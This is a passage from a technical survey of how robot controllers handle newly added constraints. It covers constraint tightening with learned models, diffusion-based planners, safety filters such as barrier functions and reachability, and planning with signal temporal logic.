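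Hewing and colleagues approximate the predicted state as normally distributed at every step. This gives up strict guarantees, but rigorous bounds tend to be very conservative and slow to compute. Their controller ran on remote-controlled race cars with a new decision every 20 milliseconds, and they report better performance and safety than with a controller that used only the basic physical model.

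They also warn against approximations that ignore how model errors accumulate. If the errors in four steps are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the error is the same at every step, the sum's standard deviation is 0.4. Learned models often repeat their errors in similar states, so assuming independence can make the margin much too small.

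The spread of predictions across an ensemble of neural networks can serve as a margin, but no theorem guarantees that the spread covers the real error.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from test runs and works with any model. The engineer records the largest prediction error in each of, say, 100 runs and takes the 96th smallest of these values. The largest error in a new run of the same kind will exceed this value with a probability of at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires at least 99 runs.

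A margin estimated from old runs is justified only for runs of the same kind. A new cost function or limit can send the machine into states those runs didn't cover. The engineer then needs new runs under the new objective, perhaps starting with a wide margin and reducing it as data comes in.

### What happens if the bound is wrong

A disturbance bound that is too low removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause a large violation. If the cart's disturbances reach 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gap between cart and plan can reach 0.4 with the same feedback. Since the plan allows for only 0.2, the cart can exceed the limit by up to 0.2.

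Consistent errors are worse than occasional ones. The feedback halves the remaining error at every step, so a single disturbance of 0.15 soon fades. But if the model is wrong by 0.15 in the same direction at every step, the gap between the cart and its plan settles at 0.3. A cart following a plan along the tightened limit of 0.8 then stays at 1.1, past the real limit.

Recursive feasibility fails as well, since the cart can end up where no acceptable plan exists. A controller with a learned model therefore needs a fallback even if its limits never change. The controller can also check the error bound by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. A single error above 0.1 proves that the bound is wrong, and the controller can then widen its margins. A long run of smaller errors supports the bound only in the states where they occurred.

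### Projecting the plans of a diffusion model

The planner DPCC combines constraint tightening with a diffusion model. Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024), in *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, trained it on 96 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm moving past six obstacles to a finish line. They then closed off further areas in three layouts. In each layout, at most 10.4% of the demonstrations avoided the closed areas.

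DPCC removes noise from a plan in 20 steps. After each one, it projects the plan τ, which means replacing it with the nearest plan that satisfies the constraints and a simple dynamics model f:

$$\min_{\tilde\tau}\ \lVert\tau-\tilde\tau\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde s_{k+1}=f(\tilde s_k,\tilde a_k),\quad \tilde s_k\in\tilde S_k,\quad \tilde a_k\in A_k$$

The s's are states, the a's are actions, and A is the set of allowed actions. S̃ is the set of allowed states with a 2.5 cm margin removed from its edges. Römer and colleagues estimated this margin from 100 runs without the new constraints.

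The table shows how often the arm reached the line without entering a closed area:

| Method | No margin | 2.5 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty gradients while removing noise | 9% | 13% |
| Projection at every step, without a dynamics model | 7% | 7% |
| One projection at the end, with a dynamics model | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

The original diffusion model, which ignored the new constraints, succeeded in 7% of runs, so the penalty helped very little. The penalty often failed to push the plan completely out of a closed area, and at other times pushed it farther than necessary. Projection without a dynamics model produced plans that the arm couldn't follow.

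With a dynamics model, the margin mattered more than the number of projections. A single projection at the end came within two percentage points of DPCC, but the arm took an average of 79 steps to reach the line, compared with 69 for DPCC. Huang and colleagues' method for the four-legged robot clips planned joint angles to the new limits without a margin, so a real joint could still overshoot them.

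The dynamics model doesn't have to be very accurate. DPCC still succeeded in 99% of runs when the model assumed a time step half the real one, and in 95% when it assumed twice the real one. Success fell to 77% when the assumed time step was four times the real one.

DPCC uses the same 2.5 cm margin at every step of the plan, even though errors accumulate. Because it replans after each action, this margin is enough to keep the next state within the limits, provided that the error bound is correct. But it doesn't ensure that a feasible plan exists from that next state. Römer and colleagues assume that one does, and DPCC has no terminal set to guarantee it. That assumption could easily fail for a fast, heavy machine that needs several steps to stop.

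### Adjusting the random inputs instead

Projection needs an explicit description of the closed areas, whereas the planner TCA-DPC, by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, needs only a function that returns the penalty for a plan and its gradient. Without changing the network's weights, TCA-DPC adjusts the random numbers from which the diffusion model generates a plan to reduce the penalty. It also adds some noise to these numbers to keep the plans varied.

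TCA-DPC generates four plans at each control step, checks them against the constraints and adjusts the penalty weight β:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(\beta_t + 500\,(f_t - 0.25),\; 0,\; 10{,}000\big)$$

Here f_t is the fraction of plans that failed the check. If all four fail, β rises by 375, and if none fail, it falls by 125. The operator therefore doesn't have to find the right weight in advance. Without a margin, average success was 82.7% when β could change and 64.7% when it was fixed at its starting value of 10.

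The arm executes a plan that passed the check if there is one. Otherwise, TCA-DPC tries up to ten more times to improve the four plans. If these attempts fail, it continues the previous plan for at most three steps, then takes the plan whose worst violation is smallest. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe these fallbacks as heuristics without a guarantee.

They used the same arm task and compared TCA-DPC with two versions of DPCC. One chooses the plan that projection changed least, and the other chooses the plan closest to the previous one. The table gives success rates for the layout with the most closed areas, over 50 runs each:

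| Planner | No margin | 2.5 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion model with a check on its plans | 48% | 38% |
| TCA-DPC | 74% | 90% |
| DPCC, least-changed plan | 46% | 100% |
| DPCC, plan closest to the previous one | 56% | 94% |

TCA-DPC did better without a margin, and DPCC did better with one, so an engineer who can describe the closed areas and estimate the error would probably choose DPCC. TCA-DPC is more useful when the constraint is available only as a penalty function.

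A margin helps only if the planner can still find plans that satisfy it. The original model performed worse with the margin because fewer of its plans passed the check. Across the three layouts, the share of control steps on which the controller had to use a fallback rose from 12% to 31%.

Both methods are slow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured about 1 second per control step for TCA-DPC and 0.7 seconds for DPCC, although Römer and colleagues had reported 80 milliseconds for DPCC on their own computer. Even at 80 milliseconds per step, DPCC could not issue 50 new commands a second.

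### Old constraints that exist only in the data

A new constraint can make a planner violate an old one that nobody wrote down. A diffusion model trained on paths through a maze learns to avoid the walls because no recorded path crosses them. If an operator adds an obstacle and penalizes only collisions with it, the planner may avoid the obstacle by going through a wall.

*MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in simulated mazes. Its planner also adjusts the random inputs of a frozen diffusion model, but it needs no gradients. It limits both the new physical cost and a measure of how unlike the training data a plan is. Adding the second limit reduced the share of paths that hit a wall from 23.2% to 3.9% and raised the share that avoided all obstacles from 67.2% to 80.7%.

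During its search, MOSAIC requires both limits to hold only on average over the plans it might sample, so individual plans can still violate them badly. If one plan in ten enters a closed area by 10 cm and the others stay out, the average violation is only 1 cm. MOSAIC therefore checks each final plan, returns the valid one with the lowest task cost, and reports that the problem is infeasible if none is valid.

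The maze test also checked each path only at its 48 waypoints, so a path could cut across the corner of an obstacle between two waypoints and still count as a success. Any planner that checks constraints only at separate time steps can miss violations between those steps. An engineer can fix this by checking more points, or by widening the margin to cover the furthest the machine can stray between checks.

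## Safety filters that correct the actions of an existing policy

An engineer can impose a new limit on a trained policy by adding a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. The policy's weights stay the same, and the filter can work with any policy or with a human driver.

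*Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action can break no limit now and still make a later failure unavoidable. The filter therefore has to check, as a planner does, whether a safe continuation exists.

### A braking car

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has an obstacle 12 m ahead. Its policy ignores the obstacle and proposes holding the same speed at every 0.1-second step. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) meters, which is 10 m at the car's current speed.

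| Distance to obstacle | Distance after another step at 10 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 11 m | 10 m | Pass the action |
| 11 m | 10 m | 10 m | Pass the action |
| 10 m | 9 m | 10 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The car comes to rest exactly at the obstacle, so a real filter would need a margin.

If a new limit appears 9 m ahead while the car is travelling at 10 m/s, no safe action exists. Even with full braking, the car crosses the limit at about 3.2 m/s and stops 1 m beyond it, so a filter can only reduce the damage.

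### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe continuation with a model, as MPC does. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended their earlier scheme for linear systems to nonlinear ones. If the policy proposes the action u_π in state s, their filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \lVert u_\pi-u_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in X,\quad u_k\in U,\quad x_H\in S$$

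Here X is the set of allowed states, U is the set of allowed actions, and S is a terminal set with a backup controller. The objective involves only the first action. The rest of the plan is a backup that has to be safe but doesn't have to do anything useful. If a backup plan exists after u_π, the filter passes u_π unchanged. Otherwise it executes the action nearest to u_π that has a backup plan.

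If S contains only states in which the car stands still, the plan for the first step needs at least 21 actions: one at constant speed and 20 to brake. If S contains every state with enough room to stop, a one-step plan is sufficient.

When the solver finds no plan, the filter tries again with a horizon of H−1, then H−2, and so on. With an exact model, the filter can therefore always fall back on the rest of its last successful plan and then on the backup controller, as SafeMPC does. With a learned model, the filter also tightens the constraints and restricts its plans to states where the model's uncertainty is low.

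Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. A policy had to learn to swing the pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past vertical. The policy succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, with no violations. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

### Control barrier functions

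A control barrier function replaces the search over plans with one inequality on the current action. The designer supplies a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a machine with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)a, the filter solves

$$\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\left[f(x)+g(x)a\right]+\alpha h(x)\ge 0$$

where a_π is the policy's action. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The machine may approach the edge of the safe set, but h can't fall faster than αh, so the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, show that a function with the required properties keeps the system in the safe set if it starts there. The problem has a quadratic objective and a linear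 constraint, so computers can solve it quickly.

For the car, h can be the distance to spare after full braking, d − v²/10. The inequality then limits the acceleration u to

$$u \le -5+\frac{5\alpha h}{v}$$

At 12 m, h is 2. With α = 1 per second, the filter immediately brakes at 4 m/s². With α = 5, it passes one action and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². With α = 10, it passes two actions and then brakes fully, as in the table. Larger values can fail because the inequality assumes continuous control, while the car travels up to a metre between decisions.

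The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function for this car. It changes at a rate of −v, which the current acceleration does not affect, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Distance can work for a robot arm that accepts velocity commands, because those commands change it directly.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates which states are safe instead of relying on a designer to find h. It starts from a function ℓ(s) that is negative only in failure states, and solves

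$$V(s)=\min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

V is the lowest value of ℓ that the machine will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. If ℓ is the car's distance to the obstacle, V is 2 at the start, since full braking stops the car 2 m short of the obstacle. V falls to 1 after the first permitted action and to 0 after the second. A third would make V −1, so the filter replaces that action with the one that maximizes V.

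Unlike a value function that adds up rewards, V records only the worst moment, so progress elsewhere can't compensate for a failure.

The exact calculation covers a grid of states. With 100 values per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million cells and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. For larger systems, researchers approximate V with reinforcement learning and a discounted version of the equation, but this loses the exact guarantee.

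### Adding a limit during operation

These filters differ in how easily they accept a constraint that nobody anticipated:

| Filter | What a new limit requires |
|---|---|
| Predictive filter | Solving again with the limit included, and a new terminal set if the old backup controller could break it |
| Barrier function with the obstacle's position in its formula | New numbers for an obstacle of the same kind, but a new function for other limits |
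| Precomputed barrier or reachability value | Recomputing it for the new unsafe set |
| Value function that takes the constraint as an input | A new input, within the range covered in training |

A predictive filter usually falls back on its last successful plan, which can fail when a new limit is added because that plan was made without it. In the example with the limit at 9 m, the old plan stops the car 1 m past the limit. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They designed it to handle model errors, but it could also help after a new limit is added, as long as some of the original filter's safe states satisfy that limit.

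Adding another barrier constraint can leave the filter without a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether safety limits and actuator limits conflict, but only for linear systems.

Separate reachability values are also hard to combine. A car might be able to avoid hitting an obstacle by braking, and avoid being hit by a truck close behind by maintaining speed. Both values are positive, but no single action avoids both collisions. The engineer has to recompute V for the two dangers together.

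### Reachability in a learned latent space

Some limits are hard to express as formulas. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets must not spill them, but it has no measurement of where the sweets are. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions, including some failures.
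2. Label the images as safe or failed, and train a classifier to serve as ℓ on the latent states.
3. Use reinforcement learning on the model's predictions to learn V and a safety policy that maximizes it.
4. At run time, predict the next latent state under the proposed action. Execute the action if V exceeds a small threshold, and use the safety policy otherwise.

The first test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem where the exact answer could be calculated. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible. A version trained on the true state instead of images avoided it from 246, so learning from images made the policy only slightly less reliable here.

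A simulated arm then had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the share with a successful, safe lift rose from 64% to 80%.

On a real robot, Nakamura and colleagues filtered a policy that often picked up the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and in three of those four only one sweet spilled. It did not change the results of a better policy. The filter worked with bags of other colours but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer than those in the training data.

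This filter has one fixed notion of failure. As Nakamura and colleagues note, a new constraint requires a new value function.

### Constraints given as an image or a sentence

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) makes the constraint an input to the safety filter. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, the world model encodes it as z_c, and the filter uses the value function V(z; z_c). Any recorded image can serve as the constraint during training, so the value function is trained on many different outcomes to avoid.

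The filter also needs a measure of how similar a state is to the image. Agrawal and colleagues train a small network that maps latent states to vectors whose similarity reflects the relevant quantity, such as the position of objects on a table. They then use conformal prediction to set how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

In tests on the simulated car with 50 constraint images, AnySafe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 0.942, compared with 0.965 for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. Its safety policy avoided failure from 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for the fixed-obstacle filter. Without the similarity network, AnySafe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.755.

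The threshold also let users control the distance. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. But these are averages, and the safety policy still failed for 8% to 12% of starting states. The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure, not the learned V used to decide when to intervene.

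On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe recognized a forbidden region that lay between two regions covered by separate fixed filters, while none of the fixed filters recognized it. AnySafe can only handle constraints that resemble images in the world model's training data, and its similarity network needs detailed labels.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" as the constraint. Their filter reads the camera images and the sentence through the vision-language part of π0.5. If the learned value rejects the proposed action, the filter samples alternatives and executes the closest one that the value accepts. They tested it in simulation on 50 scenes per task:

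| Task | Constraint met, no filter | Constraint met, with filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block, avoiding named objects | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table, avoiding named objects | 16% | 28% | 62% of dirt | 6% of dirt |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |

The filter responded to the instruction, but it protected weakly against collisions and often had serious drawbacks. Poor perception doesn't fully explain the collisions, because a version given the true object positions collided just as often in the placing task. In a separate test that steered the arm directly at the named object, collisions rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with unfamiliar ones.

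Tabbara and colleagues identified failures during training by calculating distances in simulation. They also tested eleven vision-language models as a replacement for this calculation, but the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56.4% of failures. Extending the method to spills or unstable stacks would therefore require a better source of failure labels.

### Filters for vision-language-action policies

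A VLA has to touch some objects and avoid others, so its filter must distinguish them. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get this information from the policy itself. They found that an attention head (a part of the network that weights different areas of the image) in a frozen π0.5 usually focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other tracked object as an obstacle, represents each as an ellipsoid and applies a barrier function.

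KNOWS updates the obstacles at every step. Park and colleagues compared it with a filter that fixes the obstacle's position at the start, using perfect information from the simulator. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the results were:

| Measure | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacle | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Success without collision, stationary obstacle | 16% | 59% | 57% |
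| Collisions, moving obstacle | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Success without collision, moving obstacle | 21% | 26% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, updating at every step matters more than having perfect information at the start. On a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, the filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second. If the filter finds no safe action, the robot stops. The filter protects only the end of the arm, so the elbow could still hit something.

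### Over-caution

A filter may intervene when the policy's action was safe, sometimes because its backup is weak. If the car's filter used only gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² as its backup, it would need 20 m to stop the car and would start braking much too early. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on backup controllers by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged. An engineer can enlarge that set by using a stronger backup or by searching over many backup plans, as a predictive filter does.

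Wide error margins are another cause. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a trade-off between performance and caution for machines that run near their physical limits. Better models allow narrower margins, as with the pendulum. *Safety with Agency* (2025) also describes filters that adjust where they operate as the robot's predictions of what a person will do become more or less certain.

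A filter's performance also depends on how it measures danger. In the block-lifting test, Nakamura and colleagues compared their reachability filter with one that estimates the risk of a future violation. Lowering the second filter's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced toppling only from 28% to 22%, but the share of runs in which the robot neither lifted nor toppled anything rose from 4% to 70%. The reachability filter had no such runs.

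### Filters that block the task

A filter makes the smallest correction it can, which may leave the robot stuck before it reaches its goal. Suppose the goal is directly behind a long wall and the robot's policy always drives straight at the goal. A barrier filter removes the motion into the wall but leaves the motion along it. The robot slides along the wall until it is opposite the goal and then stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that never settle. A planner could take the robot around the wall, but only if its horizon is long enough to show that the detour gets the robot closer to the goal.

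One remedy is to include progress in the filter. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds guarantees that the system stays near a reference path or converges to it, and demonstrates them on driver assistance. This requires giving the filter a reference, which makes it depend on the task. Another remedy is to have the planner predict how the filter will respond, which *Safety with Agency* calls filter-aware motion planning.

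The filter's corrections can also push a learned policy into states that its training data never covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) addresses this by training the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along different paths, such as curves to the left and right. With the same total number of demonstrations, the rate of safe success on a real arm rose from 0% to as much as 90%. The policy needs this training in advance, but the demonstrations don't have to include the obstacle that the filter will later avoid.

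Filtering can raise task success rather than reduce it. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS raised π0.5's average success rate from 56% to 69%, counting runs with collisions, probably because hitting an obstacle often ruins the task.

### Errors in the model and the measurements

A filter can pass a dangerous action if its information is wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. A filter still set for 5 m/s² starts braking only 10 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. On a dry road, a measurement that is 0.2 seconds old leads to the same impact speed, because the car is already 2 m closer to the obstacle than measured.

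Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how much accuracy matters for VLAs. His filter simulates the policy's proposed actions and passes them if it predicts no violation. Otherwise it simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy, much as the steering methods do, and takes the one with the fewest predicted violations. If every candidate is unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm. On ten long tasks, with an exact copy of the simulator as its model, the filter raised π0.5's share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

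Learned models did much worse at choosing among the alternatives. Bolla scored them by how often they ranked a safe case above an unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. Across different situations, the best scored 0.864, but so did a model that wasn't given the proposed action. Within one situation, the models that were given the action scored only 0.551 to 0.560, so they had mostly learned which situations were dangerous and little about which actions were safe in them.

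Small measurement errors also reduced the filter's safety gain. On a set of spatial tasks, a median error of 3.18 mm in the objects' positions removed 70% of the gain, though only 34% on the long tasks. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm limit on how far the robot could push an object. With large errors, the filter often calculated that the robot had already exceeded this limit.

The usual responses are wider margins, faster sensing and a fallback that doesn't depend on ranking many actions. In Bolla's tests, trying only the lifting motions whenever the proposed actions looked unsafe recovered most of the gain. The filter still had to detect the danger correctly, and it took 5 to 8 seconds to find a replacement action when it had only 0.25 seconds.

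## Objectives about order and timing: signal temporal logic

An operator may want a robot to "visit A within ten seconds, then stay out of B". An ordinary stage cost can't express this. Suppose one path passes through A and then B, and another passes through the same positions in reverse. Only the second meets the requirement, because it doesn't enter B after visiting A. But a cost that depends only on position gives both paths the same total, since the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.

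An engineer could add a timer and a flag to the state, use the flag to record whether the robot has visited A, and penalize entering B only after the flag is set. Every new requirement would need its own flags and timers. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, lets the operator write the requirement as a formula instead, and software can then check or score any trajectory against it.

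### The operators and the robustness score

The simplest formulas are predicates, which are conditions on a single moment, written μ(x) ≥ 0. If A is a circle with centre c and radius r, its predicate can use μ(x) = r − ‖x − c‖, which is positive inside the circle. Operators combine predicates into longer formulas.

In 2010, Donzé and Maler described a robustness score ρ for these formulas. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use these definitions:

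| Formula | When it is true at time t | Score at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | The condition holds at t | μ(x_t) |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | Both are true | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | At least one is true | The larger of the two scores |
| F_[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | The maximum of φ's score over that window |
| G_[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true throughout that window | The minimum of φ's score over that window |
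| φ U_[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some time t′ in the window, and φ is true from t to t′ | The maximum over t′ of the smaller of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score up to t′ |

If "then stay out of B" means for the next 20 seconds, the robot's requirement becomes

$$F_{[0,10]}\big(A \wedge G_{[0,20]}\,\neg B\big)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This formula permits something the operator may not want. The robot could visit A at 2 seconds, enter B at 4, return to A at 8 and then avoid B, and the second visit to A would satisfy the formula. To rule this out, the operator can require that the robot visit A within ten seconds and that every visit in that time be followed by 20 seconds outside B.

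Definitions of "until" also differ between papers. Raman and colleagues require φ to hold from the present moment, but *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) requires φ to hold only from the start of the time window. Suppose a robot must move slowly until it docks, and it must dock between 5 and 10 seconds from now. The second definition lets it move at any speed for the first 5 seconds.

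### A worked example

Suppose a signal x takes the values 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.9.

| Formula | Score at each step | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Always x ≤ 1 | 0.8, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 | −0.1 (minimum) |
| Eventually x ≥ 1 | −0.8, −0.4, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 (maximum) |
| Both | | −0.1 (smaller of the two) |
| Always x ≤ 1.2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Always x ≤ 1.2 and eventually x ≥ 1 | | 0.1 |

With the original limit, no signal can score above zero on both requirements. The best possible score is zero, which a signal gets by peaking at exactly 1. Raising the limit to 1.2 increases the best possible score to 0.1, which a signal gets by peaking at 1.1, halfway between the two thresholds.

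Unlike a sum of rewards, the score depends only on the critical moment, so changing 0.2 to 0.5 has no effect. Reaching A after 2 seconds scores no better than reaching it after 9, so an operator who wants the robot to hurry has to add a penalty for delay. The score also compares values from different predicates, so if one is in metres and another is in radians, the engineer has to scale them so that equal numbers represent equally serious shortfalls.

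A positive score provides a margin against prediction error. If the model's error changes each predicate's value by at most 0.05, the overall score also changes by at most 0.05, because minima and maxima can't amplify errors. Requiring a predicted score of at least 0.05 therefore works like constraint tightening with the same margin at every step.

### Formulas as mixed-integer constraints

A solver for MPC needs equations and inequalities, and a formula containing "or" or "eventually" gives it a choice. The robot may visit A at step 3 or step 4, for example, and each choice leads to a different optimization problem. Raman and colleagues represent these choices with binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, in an approach they first published in 2014. For a predicate at step t, they add

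$$\mu(x_t)\le Mz_t-\epsilon,\qquad -\mu(x_t)\le M(1-z_t)-\epsilon$$

where M is a large constant and ε a small one. If z_t = 1, the second inequality forces μ(x_t) to be positive. If z_t = 0, the first forces it to be negative. Further inequalities link these variables as the operators require. For "or", the combined variable can be 1 only if at least one of its parts is 1. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1.

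With a horizon of H steps and P predicates, this takes about H × P binary variables. The predicates must be linear, so a rectangular region needs four, one for each side. Two rectangles and a 30-step horizon require about 240 binary variables. Formulas that use only "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to predicates, contain no alternatives to choose between, so Raman and colleagues can solve them without binary variables if the rest of the problem is convex.

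Their other encoding computes the robustness score itself, so the solver can maximize it or allow a slightly negative score when no plan satisfies the formula. This can be much slower than the true-or-false encoding. In a test with 30 steps and no dynamics, both encodings took less than 0.14 seconds to solve three simple formulas. For a formula with one "eventually" inside another, the true-or-false encoding took 0.22 seconds and the robustness encoding took 239 seconds.

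Changing a deadline can mean changing only a number. In a simulated power grid, Raman and colleagues required a control error above 0.01 to fall below that level within a set time, and the controller met both a 5-second and a 10-second deadline. They also simulated a building whose rooms had to stay above a comfortable minimum temperature whenever occupied. Planning 24 half-hour steps took 0.15 seconds, plus 4.1 seconds to set up the problem, which the controller could do once in advance.

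Solving time can grow very quickly with longer horizons. In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, Kurtz and Lin (2022) use binary variables only where a formula allows a choice. They also number the options in binary, so choosing among N options takes about log₂(N + 1) variables instead of N. For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, these changes reduce the number of binary variables from 100 to 6.

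They compared the two encodings on a laptop, using a simulated robot that moves in a plane with linear dynamics:

| Task, with obstacles to avoid | Steps | Binary variables, standard | Binary variables, new | Time, standard | Time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one of two targets, and reach a goal | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 s | 0.58 s |
| | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 s | 13.3 s |
| Reach one of two goals through narrow passages | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.3 s | 5.9 s |
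| | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 169 s | 158 s |
| Visit one target from each of five pairs | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.4 s | 16.8 s |
| | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | Over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect two keys before passing their doors | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.5 s | 8.8 s |
| | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | Over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

The new encoding was faster on every 50-step task but slower on three of the four 25-step tasks, so the number of binary variables doesn't determine solving time by itself. Kurtz and Lin (2021), in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, had taken the opposite approach for a closely related logic. They made the problem larger but gave the solver better estimates of which choices could be worthwhile. This cut solving times by up to several orders of magnitude.

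Given enough time, these solvers either find a satisfying plan or prove that none exists. An operator who writes an impossible formula can therefore find out before the machine moves. But even 0.58 seconds is too slow for most robots to replan at every step. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) notes that real-time use is restricted to small systems. The method also needs dynamics that fit the solver's format. A neural network model usually doesn't fit, so an engineer would have to approximate it with linear pieces or use another method.

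### Optimizing a smoothed score

A planner with a neural network model can instead treat the robustness score as an objective. Sampling planners such as the cross-entropy method only need to compute it for each candidate. Planners that improve a plan by following gradients have more difficulty, because a minimum or maximum usually depends on one moment and gives no gradient for the others. They therefore often replace the maximum of n scores with a smooth approximation:

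$$\widetilde{\max}(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n)=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\tau\rho_i}$$

A larger τ brings the result closer to the true maximum, and the same formula with the signs reversed approximates a minimum.

The approximation can give a failing plan a positive score. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a target and misses it by 0.05 at each of four steps. The true score is −0.05, but the smoothed score is 0.089 with τ = 10 and −0.036 with τ = 100. Engineers commonly raise τ during optimization, and they should check the final plan with the exact score.

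STLCG, a 2020 software library, computes the score of any STL formula in a form that supports gradients. It works backwards through the trajectory one step at a time. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead copies the trajectory into a grid, hides the entries outside each time window and processes all the windows at once. On a GPU, this cut computing time by about 95% with one programming framework and 85% with another, compared with STLCG. STLCG++ needs more memory, especially for the "until" operator, where memory use grows with the cube of the trajectory's length. On a CPU, one version took about nine times as long as STLCG to compute "until".

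STLCG++ can also adjust the time windows in a formula by gradient descent. In one example, the robot had to reach a goal and spend as long as possible in another region on the way. The optimizer found both the path and the time window for that region, which was steps 20 to 43 of a 51-step plan. Each gradient step took about 0.09 milliseconds on a laptop, though the robot model was very simple.

Gradient methods can't prove that a formula is impossible to satisfy, and they may stop at a local minimum. Some planners gain reliability or speed by accepting fewer formulas. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) accepts "eventually always", as in reaching a charger and staying there, but not an arbitrary chain of nested "eventually" operators. A user could still require a robot to visit A before B by combining "not B until A" with "eventually B".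 This combination is slightly stricter than "eventually A, and then eventually B", because it also forbids an early visit to B.

### What the controller has to remember

Replanning requires care when a formula contains a deadline. If the controller gives its planner the original formula every second, the deadline for reaching A resets to ten seconds away each time, and a planner that saves energy by waiting could wait forever.

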